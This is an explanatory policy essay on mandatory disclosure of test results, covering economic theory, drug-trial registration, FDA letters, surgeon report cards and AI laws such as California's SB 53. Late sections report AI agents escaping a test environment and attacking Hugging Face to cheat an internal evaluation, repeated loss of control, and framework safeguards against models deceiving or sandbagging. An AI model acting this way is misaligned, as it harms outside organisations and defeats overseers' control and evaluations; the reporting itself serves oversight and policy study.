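If developers can hide bad results by not publishing them, the obvious remedy is to require them to publish every test they complete. The most serious theoretical objection is that they may then complete fewer tests.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, considered a seller who can test a product for free. Without a duty to publish results, buyers know that the seller could easily have tested, so they take silence as a sign of poor quality, and the seller ends up testing and publishing. If the law requires sellers to publish completed tests, silence can only mean that the seller didn't test. Buyers then no longer take silence as a sign of poor quality, so the seller may prefer not to test.

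Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, extended the argument to tests that cost money, and cost some firms more than others. In the example above, suppose half of developers can test for less than 0.17, on the same scale as the price, and the other half would have to pay more. Without a duty, only the developers who can test more cheaply do so, and buyers value a product with no published result at 0.41.

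| | Without a duty | With a duty to publish completed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Expected price if the developer tests | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Price if it does not test | 0.414 | 0.500 |
| Gain from testing | 0.172 | 0 |

Testing is profitable without a duty because the developer can publish a good result and hide a bad one. A duty to publish removes the option to hide, so the expected price after testing falls to the true average. It also raises the price of an untested product from 0.414 to 0.5, because buyers no longer suspect its developer of hiding a bad result. In this example, these two changes remove the whole gain from testing, so no developer tests and buyers see no results. Without the duty, half of developers test and 59% of those publish, so buyers see results for 29% of products.

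Unlike in the example, firms in Polinsky and Shavell's full model still gain something from testing under a duty to disclose, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price. In their simplest case, where demand falls in a straight line as price rises, the firm gains exactly half of what the information is worth to society, so it still tests, but too little. Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure could be better overall, and could not give a simple rule for telling which.

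The strength of the objection depends mostly on why developers test. In the example, they test only to impress buyers. Suppose instead that a test is also worth 0.10 to the developer because it helps engineers fix the product. Developers that can test for less than 0.10 will then test with or without a duty, and the duty makes them all publish. It deters only those whose tests cost between 0.10 and about 0.27, which is 0.10 plus the 0.172 in the table that they could gain by hiding bad results.

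Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017) argue in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* that heavier penalties don't solve the problem of selective reporting. In their model, stricter enforcement reduces it but also leads firms to gather less information, so the best policy may tolerate some of it. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that a seller may disclose less often when damages rise or when buyers are more likely to detect that it withheld information. One likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for the product of a seller that discloses nothing.

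Telling the public only that a test took place has a similar drawback. Buyers will assume the worst about any developer that is known to have tested but doesn't publish the result. This effectively forces developers that test to publish, which gives them the same reason not to test.

If a disclosure duty leads developers to run fewer tests, society does not always lose. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) found that sellers who may withhold results spend too much on gathering information, and that a duty on sellers to disclose is desirable. Some information raises a product's value, while some only lets the seller learn its existing value sooner. A tenth accuracy test run to get a better number for a vendor's brochure adds little, but discovering that a stroke model does badly with patients who use interpreters could save lives.

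That result depends on the seller starting out with no more knowledge than the buyer. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* considers owners who already know more than buyers before they investigate, and finds that a duty to disclose no longer gives the ideal outcome. AI developers are usually in that position. Engineers who use a model every day may suspect where it is weak, and their company can avoid a bad result by not testing for those weaknesses.

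### Requiring the test itself

One reply is that governments could require testing as well as publication. In the example, every developer would then have a result and buyers would see them all, but society would also pay for tests that cost more than they are worth. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the objection would disappear if governments could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that governments can, because regulators know too little about which tests are worthwhile.

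US product rules require some safety tests but omit related ones. Bicycle makers must test that the brakes work for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and needn't test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A rule for sepsis software could similarly require an AUC based on each patient's highest score, which at Tufts Medicine was much higher than the hour-by-hour AUC.

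A regulator could instead require "adequate" testing and leave the details to developers, who would probably choose undemanding tests. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that when sellers choose what to measure, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. In their model, a public authority could improve matters by raising the pass standard. Buyers learn almost nothing from a required test with a low standard, because nearly everyone passes.

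Liability for harm could serve some of the same purposes as a duty to disclose. If a firm must compensate everyone its product injures, whether or not it was careless, buyers have less need to know the risk. Polinsky and Shavell add that such a firm may want to publish even unfavourable information when customers can use it to protect themselves. A vendor that had to pay for every missed stroke would have good reason to warn nurses about the risk to patients who use interpreters. If the firm is liable only for carelessness, and takes proper care, its incentives to disclose are the same as with no liability.

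### Hospital software

Hospitals that buy prediction software fit the theory's assumptions fairly well. They know the vendor has tested its model, because nobody can build one without measuring its accuracy. They want an accurate product, and a large hospital can check the vendor's claim on its own patients. These conditions may explain why Epic gave its customers AUCs for its prediction tools even though no law required it to.

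But they gave Epic little reason to volunteer anything beyond that headline figure. Hospitals knew that Epic had tested its sepsis model, but like Dye's buyers, they couldn't know whether the seller had more results, such as from tests that used a stricter definition of sepsis or counted only scores from before treatment began. Proof is also harder than with boxes of apples, because even though Epic's figures were true under its own definition of sepsis, many hospitals couldn't easily find out what those figures would mean for their own patients.

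A duty to publish completed tests would probably not stop vendors from running their main accuracy tests, which they need to build and sell the product. It might discourage optional tests, such as those on small groups of patients, where a vendor could expect poor results and buyers might never have asked for them. A rule that listed the most important of these tests would remove much of the temptation to skip them.

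### Frontier models

The theory fits the ordinary performance of frontier models quite well. Developers advertise scores in mathematics and programming, outsiders can repeat many of the tests, and customers can assume that an unpublished score was poor.

Dangerous capabilities are different because they mostly put people other than the buyers at risk. A company that wants a chatbot to answer customers' emails won't pay less because the same model could help someone make a virus. It might even pay more, since a model that is good at virology is probably good at other biology too. If sales don't fall, the developer loses little by withholding the results, however suspicious the public becomes. Any pressure to publish has to come from governments, employees, investors or large deployers that worry about their reputations.

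Public criticism may also lead developers to publish. xAI published Grok 4's results after researchers criticised it for not releasing them, though it never said whether that was the reason. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published results that look bad for safety, including OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That report is weak evidence of what developers would do without a law, because such a result also shows potential customers that the model is very capable, and California and the European Union already required some disclosure by then.

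Outsiders are also less sure which tests exist, as with DeepSeek's R1. If only employees use a model, the public may not know it exists. Liability is a weaker substitute for a legal duty to disclose for an AI developer than for a bicycle maker, because no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

The objection that a duty to publish would deter testing is only partly convincing for these companies. They need to know what their models can do to improve them, set safeguards and avoid a disaster that could ruin the business, so most routine testing would probably continue. A duty is more likely to deter human uplift trials, which can produce alarming results. Developers already release flagship models without these trials, probably because they are slow and expensive, and a duty that covered only completed trials would give developers another reason not to start one.

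## What happened when other industries were made to publish test results?

Drug companies and medical researchers in the United States have been legally required to publish many of their trial results since 2007, so their record shows how such a requirement works in practice. Drugs also make a good comparison because the regulator, the FDA, has the full results even when doctors don't. To get a drug approved, a company must give the FDA the results of all its main trials in patients, including those that failed. The FDA sees each trial's plan before the trial starts, so a company can't hide an unwelcome trial from it or secretly change what the trial was meant to measure.

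### Antidepressants

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, to medical journal articles on the same trials. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive, meaning roughly that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the trial's main outcome. Journal articles covered 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) looked positive.

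Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| Drugs | FDA's judgment | Article agreed with the FDA | Article made the trial look positive | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 38 positive | 37 | – | 1 |
| Older | 36 negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Newer | 15 positive | 15 | – | 0 |
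| Newer | 15 not positive | 7 | 2 | 6 |

The share of failed trials reported accurately rose from about a tenth to nearly half. (The older figure is 4 of 37 in the 2022 paper, slightly different from the original count.) The two newer trials in the fourth column had each failed, but the company published them together and handled patients who dropped out differently, which made the combined result statistically significant. Readers had to reach the fifth page of the results to learn that each trial had failed.

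Selective publication also made the drugs look stronger. Researchers measure a drug's effect as the gap between the drug and placebo groups, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. For the older drugs, the effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 32% higher, at 0.41, in the journals. For the newer ones, it was 0.24 in the FDA's data and about 21% higher, at 0.29, in the journals, but this difference disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. Overall, the drugs worked better than placebo, but less well than doctors had reason to think.

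The 2022 data also show that trials entered in a public registry were published more often. Of the 30 newer trials, 22 were registered, and all 22 appeared in a journal. Only two of the eight without a registry number did. This is weak evidence that registration caused the difference, since five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, and the unregistered trials were probably older.

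Turner and colleagues think that new rules played a major part in the improvement, but they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough on their own. Some of the pressure came from outside government. In 2004, a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials whose researchers had registered them in advance, and registrations rose 73% over five months in 2005.

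### Tamiflu

Even when a trial appears in a journal, the article leaves out most of what the company knows. These omissions were the subject of a long dispute over Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments had spent billions of dollars stockpiling. Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, was assessing the drug for the British government and wanted the clinical study reports, the detailed accounts of each trial that companies prepare for regulators.

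Peter Doshi, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2012) that Tamiflu's maker, Roche, had promised the full reports in December 2009. Roche maintained that it had supplied enough information for the review. The editor of the *BMJ*, a medical journal working with Cochrane, then appealed to a member of Roche's board in Godlee (2012), *Open letter to Roche about oseltamivir trial data*. Applied Clinical Trials reported that Roche agreed the following April to release reports on all 74 of its trials, edited to protect patients' confidentiality and its own commercial interests.

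The reviewers needed nearly four years to get the full set of reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza. They describe the effort and announce the release of all 107 reports in Dryad's *Tamiflu, Relenza, and influenza* (2014). Their review found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and did not clearly reduce hospital admissions.

Some of the reports had come from the European Medicines Agency, which regulates drugs in the European Union, so a public body already had access to them. Yet the reviewers say that the World Health Organization, the CDC and its European counterpart, which all advise governments on flu, had never examined the reports.

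### What US law requires

The 2007 law covers most trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the FDA regulates. It leaves out the earliest safety trials, small feasibility studies of devices, and studies that only observe patients. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* gives the two main deadlines. Whoever is responsible for a trial must register it on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and must file summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome.

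The registration states the trial's design and the outcomes it will measure. The results must cover what happened to the participants, the findings for each main and secondary outcome, and any harmful events. Researchers must also file the trial's full plan, so readers can check whether the reported outcomes match the planned ones.

Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) describe the exceptions in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. A company seeking approval for a new product, or for a new use of an existing one, can delay reporting its results by up to two years, and anyone with a good reason can ask for more time. Califf and colleagues estimate that the law covers fewer than 15% of the studies registered and started between 2017 and early 2023.

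If results are missing, the FDA sends a preliminary notice and may follow it with a formal one. It can then impose a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in a case, plus up to $10,000 a day if the results are still missing after 30 days. The government adjusts these amounts for inflation. A company that withheld results for another year could owe about $3.65 million. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* notes that federal agencies can also withhold research grants.

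### How many comply

In spring 2026, the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials that were past their reporting deadline and very probably covered by the law had no results on the website. It had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. In Europe, *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reported in November that only 48% of trial results had appeared within the legal time limit and that regulators were planning tougher enforcement. The European figure counts only results published on time, so it doesn't show that European researchers comply less often.

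The FDA has rarely gone beyond reminders. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that two more letters went to the companies Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026. The public list of formal notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page showed no fine against any of the first eight recipients. Turner and colleagues pointed out that the fines the FDA could have imposed had passed $5 billion by 2022.

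This leniency was deliberate. When campaigners petitioned the FDA to start issuing fines, it refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary notices (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* describes the exchange). Califf and colleagues argue that notices have worked very well for the trials they covered. If so, the FDA could probably raise compliance substantially just by sending more.

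Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time of the reminders, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who write about FDA law, think deliberate concealment is much less common than missed deadlines, staff turnover and defunct companies. Califf and colleagues report that industry complies better than universities, which fits Wicks and Clissold's view, because companies usually have more money at stake in a bad result and so more reason to hide it. But the FDA's 29.6% doesn't show whether the missing results were worse than the published ones, which determines how badly their absence misleads doctors.

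### The FDA's rejection letters

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug as it stands, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. For many years it generally kept these letters confidential while an application was pending, so investors and patients relied on the company's own account of the problems.

Peter Lurie and other FDA researchers checked those accounts in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015) by comparing 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) reported that companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters, and that in about a fifth of cases the release matched nothing in the letter. Overall, the companies mentioned 14% of the points the FDA made.

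Some of the problems that companies left out of their press releases were much more serious than factory faults. The FDA had raised high death rates among trial participants in seven letters, but only one company mentioned this, according to AJMC. Companies also left out about 40% of the FDA's requests for a new trial of safety or efficacy. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found even less disclosure at an earlier stage, when the FDA declines to review an application. Companies disclosed 16 of 103 such refusals and 5% of the reasons.

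In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters, with trade secrets removed. All were for drugs it had since approved, and *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) pointed out that most were already public. That September, the FDA made a more important change by releasing 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promising to publish new ones promptly.

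The promise lasted about seven months. The FDA paused prompt publication in April 2026 after a petition from the law firm Covington & Burling, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) described the releases as apparently paused in November. In RAPS's *Expert*, Eva Temkin, a lawyer at another firm, argues that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations. The FDA has since put on its agenda a rule that would allow such releases. It might have avoided the pause by changing the regulations first.

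### Report cards for heart surgeons

The case against compulsory publication is stronger when the people who produce the results can choose whom to treat. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992.

Surgeons can lower their death rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. Suppose a surgeon treats 80 patients with a 1% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon refuses 15 of the high-risk patients, it falls to 1.5% with no improvement in surgery. Both states adjusted their figures for patients' health, but a surgeon can see signs of frailty that aren't recorded in any database.

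*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether this happened by comparing trends among elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states from 1987 to 1994. Among patients who had surgery, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, but these patients had also become healthier, so the fall alone couldn't show that the report cards had worked. The researchers therefore looked at everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, since hospitals can't easily choose who arrives with one.

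Among these patients, the healthier ones had more bypass operations and benefited slightly. The sicker ones, who had been in hospital during the previous year, had more repeat heart attacks, and their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was mixed. In an earlier survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

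The report cards also did some good, because more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. The study covers at most the first four years, which is too short for poor surgeons to leave the field or for hospitals to invest much in improvement. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has a particular operation, so that surgeons would gain less by refusing patients.

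### Does anyone read the disclosures?

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) reviewed evidence on compulsory disclosures in lending, medicine, online contracts and other areas, and concluded that people mostly don't read them, don't understand them, or don't use them. About one online shopper in a thousand looks at the terms and conditions, for a median of 29 seconds. One software company offered $1,000 in its licence agreement, and nobody claimed it until four months and 3,000 downloads later. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also worry that lawmakers adopt disclosure rules because such rules are politically easy, and then neglect better forms of regulation.

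They concede that nutrition labels have been fairly successful. Eric Orts, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, adds other examples in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, including company accounts and fuel-economy figures for cars. He argues that having to report something can also make a company examine its own conduct.

The objection is most convincing for documents that ordinary people must read before making a decision. A system card of more than 200 pages will do little for most chatbot users. But trial results can help patients who never see them, because researchers pool the results and doctors follow the advice based on them. Turner's group needed only a few people who could read the FDA's reviews to show that the journals were misleading everyone else.

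### What carries over to AI

AI developers could register tests in the same way. Before a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer would file the model version, the number of questions and runs, the grading rules, and the score that would cause concern. Readers could then tell whether a published score came from the only attempt or was the best of 27. The developer could keep the questions private.

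Registration works for drug trials partly because they are hard to hide. They take months and involve hospitals and often hundreds of patients. An AI developer can run many tests in an afternoon, look at the scores, and then register one as if it had not yet begun. A registry would therefore need some way to catch unregistered runs, such as an auditor who can inspect the developer's logs. Registration would be easier to enforce for human uplift trials and for tests at hospitals, because people outside the company know that they took place.

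The deadlines for publishing drug trial results would be far too long for AI evaluations. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a result published a year after the test would often describe a model that few people still used. A deadline tied to the model's release would make more sense, with new results due after any major update, because a developer can change a model while customers are using it, whereas an approved drug keeps the same active ingredient.

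The surgeons' report cards are a warning against letting developers choose what to count. If vendors of sepsis software had to publish accuracy figures but could choose which hospitals the figures came from, they would have good reason to pick those with healthier patients, where the original Epic model did best. Results from every hospital that uses the software would be harder to manipulate, though vendors might then avoid selling to hospitals with very sick patients.

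Drug trials provide little evidence on whether a duty to publish would deter testing, because companies can't sell a new drug without running trials. That requirement also gives the FDA leverage over companies. A publication rule for AI wouldn't give regulators the same leverage unless governments also controlled AI releases.

Drug results are also much safer to publish. The FDA can usually black out trade secrets and patients' details and leave a useful document. The same approach would work for most AI evaluations, but not for the cryptography findings of December 2026.

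## What does the law now require developers to disclose, and to whom?

Several laws require AI developers to disclose information, but none makes them publish test results in the detail that US law requires for drug trials. California's law requires disclosure mainly to the public, the European Union's rules for general-purpose models mainly to a regulator, and US certification rules for health-record software mainly to the hospitals that use it. Congress is still debating federal bills, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

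| Rule | The public gets | Deployers get | Regulators get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Nothing extra | Summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Nothing extra | Incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, since August 2025 | A summary, if needed to reduce risk | Documentation, for companies that build on the model | A full report on each model; serious incidents |
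| US health-record certification, as adopted in 2024 | A summary of how the vendor manages risk | Details of each predictive tool, including accuracy | Proof that the software shows those details |
| FDA device review | A short summary | Labelling | The company's test evidence |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies some power to check their claims. Lawmakers also wanted evidence that could inform later laws.

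The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers and large frontier developers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had combined revenue with its affiliates above $500 million in the previous year.

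Both groups must publish a transparency report by the day they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The smaller companies can leave out test results and give only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer.

Large developers must add summaries of:

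- their assessments of catastrophic risk under their own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- anything else they did to follow the framework for that model.

A system card that covers these points is enough. Large developers must also publish the framework itself, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

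A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The law therefore does not cover a model's accuracy on medical questions, mathematics score or Chatbot Arena rank.

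The word "summaries" gives developers wide discretion over how much to disclose. Unlike the STREAM standard, SB 53 doesn't require them to report the number of questions, the number of runs or the margin of error. A developer could probably comply by writing that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons and found the risk to be below its threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish far more than that.

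SB 53 doesn't require any particular test either. Developers have to publish the results of assessments under their own frameworks, so a company that promises fewer tests will have fewer results to publish. That could discourage testing, as Polinsky and Shavell warned, but probably not much. A large developer must at least publicly explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, and critics would notice if that explanation lacked detail.

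Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't assign anyone to check whether the redactions were necessary.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations. Large developers that fail to publish a required document, make a forbidden statement, fail to report an incident or break their own framework face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A company that barely meets the revenue threshold takes in $1 million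 about every 18 hours, so the fine matters much less than the publicity and legal trouble that would come with it.

### Models that only employees use

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their risk assessments for models they use internally. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the month the bill became law, lawmakers removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

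Large developers now send summaries of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that handles disasters. They do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. Only staff with a specific need may see the summaries, and nobody can obtain them through the state's public-records law. From 2027, the office must give the governor and the legislature an annual report on serious incidents, with the details combined and the companies' names removed. The office doesn't have to report on the internal-use summaries.

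The legislature kept these documents secret because releasing them might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold descriptions of a company's security flaws, but a weaker reason to withhold an internal model's score on a public programming test or the share of the model's work that a person reviews.

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from punishing employees who work on the risk of serious incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. Lawmakers removed protection for contractors before the bill passed.

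### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Less than six weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that this was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. The framework called for extra safeguards at that level in case the model deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

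OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, though it said it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project objected that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing long tasks alone. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

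The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. By December 2026, there was no public sign of a penalty or a ruling.

OpenAI wrote the rule, chose the tests and decided what both meant, so an outsider would find the dispute hard to settle. Even if OpenAI honestly believed its reading, that might not be a complete defence, because the law's good-faith exception covers misleading statements and doesn't mention failures to follow a framework. But a court would first have to decide what the framework required. It is harder to prove that a company broke a vague promise, and frameworks were already vague before they became binding.

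Still, the complaint was possible only because the framework and the system card were public. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card in 2025, critics could accuse it of breaking a voluntary pledge, but a company that breaks its framework now risks a lawsuit.

The Midas Project made a simpler accusation in September. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. It promised to assess every new model for four kinds of risk (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and place the model in one of three tiers for each. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not published a tier for any major model since then, including the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

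OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. This complaint looks stronger than the first because it depends less on interpretation. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers without publishing them or never assigned them at all. In the first case, its transparency reports were probably incomplete, and in the second, it probably broke its own framework.

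### Why the Hugging Face attack didn't count

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it to them. The models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation.

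OpenAI disclosed the attack itself. The state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

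- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

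The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. That leaves deception, the only category of incident that doesn't require harm. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, but the state would have had to conclude that the agents deceived the company and that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Earlier drafts defined some of the other categories more broadly, but lawmakers limited them to incidents that cause actual harm.

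SB 53's other main duty, publishing a transparency report, applies when a developer makes a model available to outsiders. OpenAI hadn't released these models, so this duty didn't apply. Even if the attack had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have reported it confidentially to the emergency office. The public might have learned of it only as part of an anonymous total in 2027.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. They would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had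 called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

Monitoring would probably have helped, since OpenAI didn't notice the attack for days. But a duty to monitor wouldn't require developers to report what they find, so the amendment would also need a wider definition of a reportable incident. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI software company, who thinks new rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that can't easily afford them. That worry is reasonable if California extends the rules to many more companies, but it matters less if the new duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

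OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session. The gap apparently remained open in the autumn, because *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, still recommended wider incident reporting. It also proposed state safety standards, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. These are recommendations, and they grew out of an order Newsom gave state agencies in September (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

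The attorney general has meanwhile used older laws. His office subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and he announced a lawsuit in November. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. In the complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

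The state learned that number from an investigation, and it became public through a lawsuit. But a subpoena is a slow way to get test records from a company that resists. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI had so far supplied little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages about selected incidents. The court has not yet tested these claims.

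### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally stronger than California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep records of their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amended act applies to the same kind of large developer as California's law and also requires a public safety framework. The main differences are that developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish annual reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline helps only if an event counts as a safety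 incident, and that definition was the problem with the Hugging Face attack.

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of the duties it places on large frontier developers. Developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and they must hire a third party every year to audit whether they have complied with the law. OpenAI supported both this law and a New York one.

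The annual audit restores a check that California's lawmakers removed. An auditor could ask OpenAI whether it had assigned the missing risk tiers instead of guessing from its system cards. But the audit concerns compliance, so a developer could pass after running a poor test exactly as its framework described. The auditor might not repeat any tests or check any scores.

California has since begun to prepare for AI audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two bills on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by January 2029. The bills mostly settle who may carry out these checks. A general duty on developers to undergo them is among the November recommendations.

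### The European Union's model reports

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

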